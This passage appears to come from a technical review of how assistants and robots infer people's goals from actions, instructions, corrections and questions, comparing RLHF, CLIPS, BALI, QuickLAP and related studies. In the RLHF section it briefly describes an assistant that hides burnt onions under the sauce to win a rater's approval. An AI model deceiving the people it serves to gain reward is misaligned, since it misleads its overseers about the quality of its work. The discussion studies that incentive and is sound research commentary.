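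The type of feedback a person chooses can also be informative. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it probably considers the whole plan bad, or dangerous. An assistant can also request whichever type of feedback would remove the most uncertainty. In the small environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best at first, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

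### Learning from ratings and comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People see two replies to the same request and pick the better one, or they rate single replies. A network called a reward model learns to predict these judgements, usually with the Boltzmann formula for two options:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

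Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies to which the reward model gives high scores.

This method requires raters to stop and judge, whereas inferring a goal from actions uses what people already do, such as a cook chopping an onion for a meal. Raters also usually judge a single reply, but the value of one step in a kitchen may not be clear until the meal is finished. A rater can judge the whole meal instead, but one comparison then provides at most one bit of information on average about a sequence of perhaps twenty steps.

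The two methods also handle uncertainty about preferences differently. If 60% of raters like cheese on their stew, a standard reward model will score stew with cheese higher, and an assistant trained with that model may add cheese for everyone. An assistant that tracks the probability that this particular cook likes cheese starts at 60% and can wait to see whether the cook reaches for it.

RLHF rewards an assistant for whatever pleases the rater. If the assistant burns the onions and hides them under the sauce, a rater who sees only the finished plate may prefer it to one with the burnt onions showing. Laidlaw and colleagues, who built AssistanceZero, argue that assistance games remove this incentive to deceive because the reward depends on what the person wants rather than what they approve of. However, the designer still has to give the assistant a model of how the person behaves, and if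 that model is bad, the assistant will work confidently towards the wrong goal.

RLHF lets people judge results that they could not produce themselves. The rater sees both options, so the designer does not have to guess which alternatives the person had in mind, a common source of error in interpreting actions. RLHF also needs no list of goals and no model of how people plan. Companies have used it to train assistants for very large numbers of people, whereas most methods for inferring goals from actions have been tried only in small games. An assistant trained with RLHF can also ask about a person's wishes if raters reward it for asking. The fine-tuned Minecraft assistant learned by imitation, so its poor results are not evidence against RLHF.

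### Adding an instruction to actions

In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) measured how much a single instruction adds to what people can infer from actions. They made 20 animations of a person and a robot working together to reach one of four gems in a maze. Some gems were behind locked doors, so the person might begin by asking, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Sixty people saw the animations with the instruction and another 60 saw them without it. Both groups guessed which gem was the goal at several points during the animations.

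The researchers compared these guesses with a model that computes a joint plan for each gem. The model uses a version of GPT-3 to estimate how likely the person would be to give that instruction as a summary of each plan, then applies Bayes' rule to the instruction and the moves. The model's estimates correlated with people's average guesses at 0.965 when both the model and the people had the instruction, and at 0.925 when neither did.

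The table shows the average probability given to the right gem.

| | Before anyone moved | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction doubled people's belief in the right gem before the first move, a gain of roughly one bit of information. The moves in the first half then added little, because an observer who already knows the request was to unlock the blue door learns hardly anything new from seeing a robot fetch a blue key. By the end, people who had seen only the actions believed in the right gem almost as strongly as those who also had the instruction. The instruction therefore mainly helped people infer the right gem sooner, which matters more to an assistant that has to help than to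 an observer who only has to guess.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) turned the observer into a helper called CLIPS. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals it still considers possible. In one household task, a person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" CLIPS can infer from the plates that the person needs three of each. In a maze with two red doors, it unlocks the one that leads to two of the likely gems.

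An observer can use both partners' moves as evidence, but an assistant that does the same may infer from its own inaction that the person wants something that requires no help. CLIPS therefore updates its belief only on what the person does and says, and treats its own actions as causes of the new situation.

The researchers tested it on 30 maze problems and 25 household problems. Plan length is relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means a plan 26% longer.

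| Evidence used | Belief in right goal, maze | Plan length, maze | Belief in right goal, household | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and language | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Language only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

The 100 people who judged the maze problems gave the right gem an average probability of 0.67. The researchers designed the problems to vary how much the actions and the instruction revealed, and in some problems the person had not yet acted, so these figures do not show that actions are generally a poor source of preferences. In the earlier study, actions alone brought a similar model to 0.98 once it had seen enough of them. The person CLIPS helped was also simulated.

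### Actions, words and questions in the kitchen

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026) extends the comparison to a robot that can ask questions as well as act. The robot's method, BALI, starts with a cook's vague wish, such as "a sweet, healthy breakfast". A language model proposes meals that fit both the wish and the cook's actions so far. BALI then scores the robot's possible next steps by how well they suit those meals and the wish, looks a few steps ahead, and takes the first step of the best sequence.

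The experiment used 967 simulated cooking sessions. In each, the cook was making one of 30 meals and had stated two preferences, but the robot did not have the list of meals. "Mistakes" is the number of unnecessary steps per session, and "right meal" is the share of steps at which the robot's best guess was correct.

| Method | Mistakes | Right meal |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
| Language only, small model | 13.1 | 56% |
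| Language only, large model | 11.4 | 45% |
| BALI without questions, small model | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 79% |

Combining actions with language more than halved the robot's mistakes but hardly improved its guesses about the meal. Evidently, a robot can take many useful steps without knowing the exact meal. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the robot's questions, which averaged about two per session.

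Part of the drop in mistakes may come from BALI's planning, because the language-only robots chose one step at a time. The paper's timing figures are also hard to reconcile with its accuracy figures. With questions, the last wrong guess supposedly came 6–7% of the way through a session, which would mean accuracy of at least 93%.

Actions were much more useful when the robot knew the 30 meals. A robot that used only actions, and had examples of how people prepare each meal, made 2.1 mistakes per session, while small and large language-only models both made about 6.2. BALI made 1.9 with only the list of meals, 0.12 when it also had the examples, and none when it also asked questions. So actions are a strong source when the assistant knows the options and how people carry them out, and words help most when it does not.

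The simulated cooks never made mistakes. In three trials with a real robot arm, the participants were members of the research group and said each action aloud so that the robot could recognise it, so those trials do not show how well the robot could have recognised silent actions.

### What people leave out of instructions

*The Human–VLA Communication Gap* measured what people leave out of instructions. Fifty people watched demonstrations of 15 robot tasks and, for each one, wrote the instruction they would give another person, 750 in total. The researchers broke each task into single moves, each with an action, an object and a destination, and checked which of these the instruction included.

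| | Tasks with one move | Tasks with three or more moves |
|---|---|---|
| Words per instruction | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Parts mentioned in some form | 95% | 74% |
| Parts named directly | 89% | 27% |
| Moves listed separately, as a share of all moves | 100% | 21% |

As the tasks grew, people stopped listing moves and instead described a rule or a result, such as "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin". This is efficient between people because the listener can look at the table and work out the moves.

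The researchers then tested three trained robot policies on 120 simulated tasks. They used generated instructions that left out one kind of information at a time, rather than the 750 instructions people had written. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time with fully explicit instructions. The next table shows how many percentage points its success rate fell with less explicit ones.

| Change to the instruction | Points lost |
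|---|---|
| Identifies things by the scene ("the bin on the left") | 2.8 |
| States the result instead of the action | 4.5 |
| Groups several moves in one phrase | 7.6 |
| Describes the whole set ("all the yellow objects") | 10.4 |
| Leaves out the objects and destinations | 11.1 |
| States only a wish ("I want the objects sorted by colour") | 15.2 |

The policies were therefore fairly good at working out which bin a person meant but bad at working out the steps, which people increasingly leave out. Some of their failures had nothing to do with interpretation. Another policy, π0-FAST, succeeded 8.2% of the time when it received explicit commands all at once and 19.5% of the time when it received the same commands one at a time.

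Watching the person could supply some of the missing steps. A person who asks for the objects to be sorted and puts a yellow mug in the left bin has demonstrated one move, including its action, object and destination, and has probably ruled out sorting by size. The study did not test whether a policy could use such demonstrations.

### Combining a push with a sentence

A push on a robot's arm has the opposite weakness. It is precise about where the arm should go but ambiguous about why. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combined pushes with speech by having a language model extract three things from what the person says: which features it concerns, how their weights should change, and how confident the model is in that change. For each feature, the robot then updates its weight as follows:

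θ_new = θ_old + v · (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (v + σ²)

ΔΦ is how much the push changed the feature, and μ is the change in weight that the words suggest. σ² is the uncertainty in μ, so it is small when the language model is confident. v controls how freely the weight can change, and is large only for features the words are about.

In the earlier mug example, a downward push (ΔΦ = −1.5 for height and 0.5 for tilt) moved the weight on height from 0 to −0.6 and accidentally moved the weight on tilt from −1.0 to −0.8. Without speech, v = 0.4 gives the same result here. Suppose the person also says "lower", which the language model interprets as a change of −1.0 in the weight on height, with σ² = 0.4. The weight on height then becomes −0.8, a larger change than the push alone produced. Because "lower" does not refer to tilt, v for tilt drops to 0.004 and the weight on tilt stays at almost exactly −1.0,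 so the robot no longer learns to accept tilting that could spill the coffee.

In simulations with a robot arm, the average error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with pushes and speech. A version that used only the language model's suggestion had an error of 0.043. That version still relied on the push, because the language model had received a description of what the push changed, and it did worse without that description.

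In a test with real speech, fifteen people without special expertise corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice. This time, the combined method had significantly lower error than either the language-only version or steering alone, and people preferred it to both. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which did not match any of the car's features, and one person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle by mistake. The combined method did better because it could use the steering when the words were unclear and the words when the steering was wrong. But people did not find it significantly easier to use, and processing each spoken correction took roughly three to six seconds.

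### Telling the person what the assistant knows

A person can choose better signals if they know what the assistant has not yet understood. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot tells the person in words which part of the task it does not understand, and the person then moves the robot's arm to show it the details of that part.

Mirenzi and Admoni studied how several people teach the same robot. For example, one family member might show it where the cups go, and another, who was out of the room, might waste time showing it the same thing. In their method, the robot estimates what the teacher thinks the robot knows, then shows a pair of table layouts that corrects the teacher's biggest misunderstanding. In simulations with four teachers taking turns, this reduced the comparisons needed per feature from about 1.1 to 0.95.

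Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a hidden artificial teacher. The robot ended up closer to the right layout when it showed these corrections than when it showed nothing or its current best guess. The effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations. The participants' own turns did not improve the robot's choices significantly more when it showed corrections than when it showed its best guess.

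### Which preferences suit which channel

Words are best for rules that apply beyond the present task. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared instructions, which name an action, with descriptions, which state how good or bad a feature is. In their example, an expert guiding a mushroom forager can say which mushroom to pick or explain which colours are dangerous. The value of a sentence over H decisions is:

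U = (1/H) · value now + (1 − 1/H) · average value later

Suppose "fetch the butter" is worth 1 point on the current decision and an average of 0.2 on each later one, while "I like rich food" is worth 0.6 now and an average of 0.5 on each later decision. The instruction has the higher total over one or two decisions, and the description has the higher total over three or more. In the simulations of Sumers and colleagues, instructions worked better when the listener would act only once, and descriptions worked better when it would act alone for longer. A single action in a kitchen has much the same limitation as an instruction, because it shows what to do now and leaves the assistant to infer the general rule.

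Exceptions and prohibitions are especially hard to show through actions. If a cook without an allergy would put nuts in 10% of meals, seeing twenty meals without nuts would raise an assistant's belief in an allergy from 0.50 to only 0.89, while one sentence could settle the matter. Giving the reason is even more useful, because an assistant that knows the cook leaves out nuts for a guest with an allergy can also avoid almond milk, and can offer nuts again when the guest has gone home.

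Actions show positions more precisely than words do. On a shelf one metre long, the words "on the left" provide one bit about where a jar should go. Putting the jar down shows the position to the nearest centimetre, which is 6.6 bits. The assistant should not treat all of that precision as a preference, because the cook may not care about differences of less than ten centimetres. Actions are probably also better for showing forces and habits. Few people could say how hard they knead dough, and someone who always washes up between steps may never think to mention it. None of these studies compared words with actions for forces or habits, so this rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

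Demonstrations and language also fail for different reasons. In an experiment described in *Show or Tell?* (2020), researchers removed important visual information that teacher and learner would otherwise have shared. Teachers who demonstrated used similar strategies with or without it, but teachers who typed messages used very different language. Words were more precise when they worked, but some teachers named the most valuable objects at once and mentioned the worthless ones late or never. In the simulations in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), language was more robust when the teacher was bad at the task, while learners who relied on demonstrations failed if they had little data. Language is therefore the better choice for a cook who is clumsy but articulate, and demonstration is better for one who cannot tell what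 the robot sees.

### When a question is worth the interruption

BALI's rule for asking compares the robot's uncertainty with the cost of interrupting. With n possible goals, the robot asks if

H > C · log n

The cost C is high just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot does not ask twice in quick succession. It chooses the question whose answers would reduce its uncertainty most on average.

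The weakness of this rule is that it ignores whether the uncertainty affects what the robot should do next. In the earlier lettuce example, 11 meals remain equally likely, so H is as high as it can be for 11 goals. The rule would soon lead the robot to ask, even though the robot could first fetch the ingredients that all 11 meals share.

A better test is whether the answer to a question would change what the assistant does, and by how much. In the sandwich-or-soup task, suppose the cook has fetched one slice of bread, a right move gains 1, a wrong move loses c, and asking a question loses k but always reveals the cook's goal.

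| Robot's choice | Average gain if c = 1 | Average gain if c = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch more bread now | 0.2 | −3.0 |
| Watch one more action, then decide | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ask | 1 − k | 1 − k |

If waiting has no penalty, asking is better than watching only when k is below 0.4 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. But if the robot fetches the meat instead, a perfectly rational cook's next action will identify the meal, as explained earlier, so the robot has no reason to ask.

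Questions are most useful when no such shared step remains, or when the cook's actions will reveal the answer too late. An assistant should ask before pouring stock over the bread, and should ask about allergies before anyone starts cooking. It can wait until the end to ask whether the cook wants mustard on a sandwich, unless the mustard is in the cellar and will take time to fetch.

A robot can ask a question without using words. In one of Ghose and colleagues' trials with a real robot, the participant had fetched vegetables that suited several meals, and the robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. In a noisy kitchen, a robot could instead hold out both, and the cook could answer by taking one.
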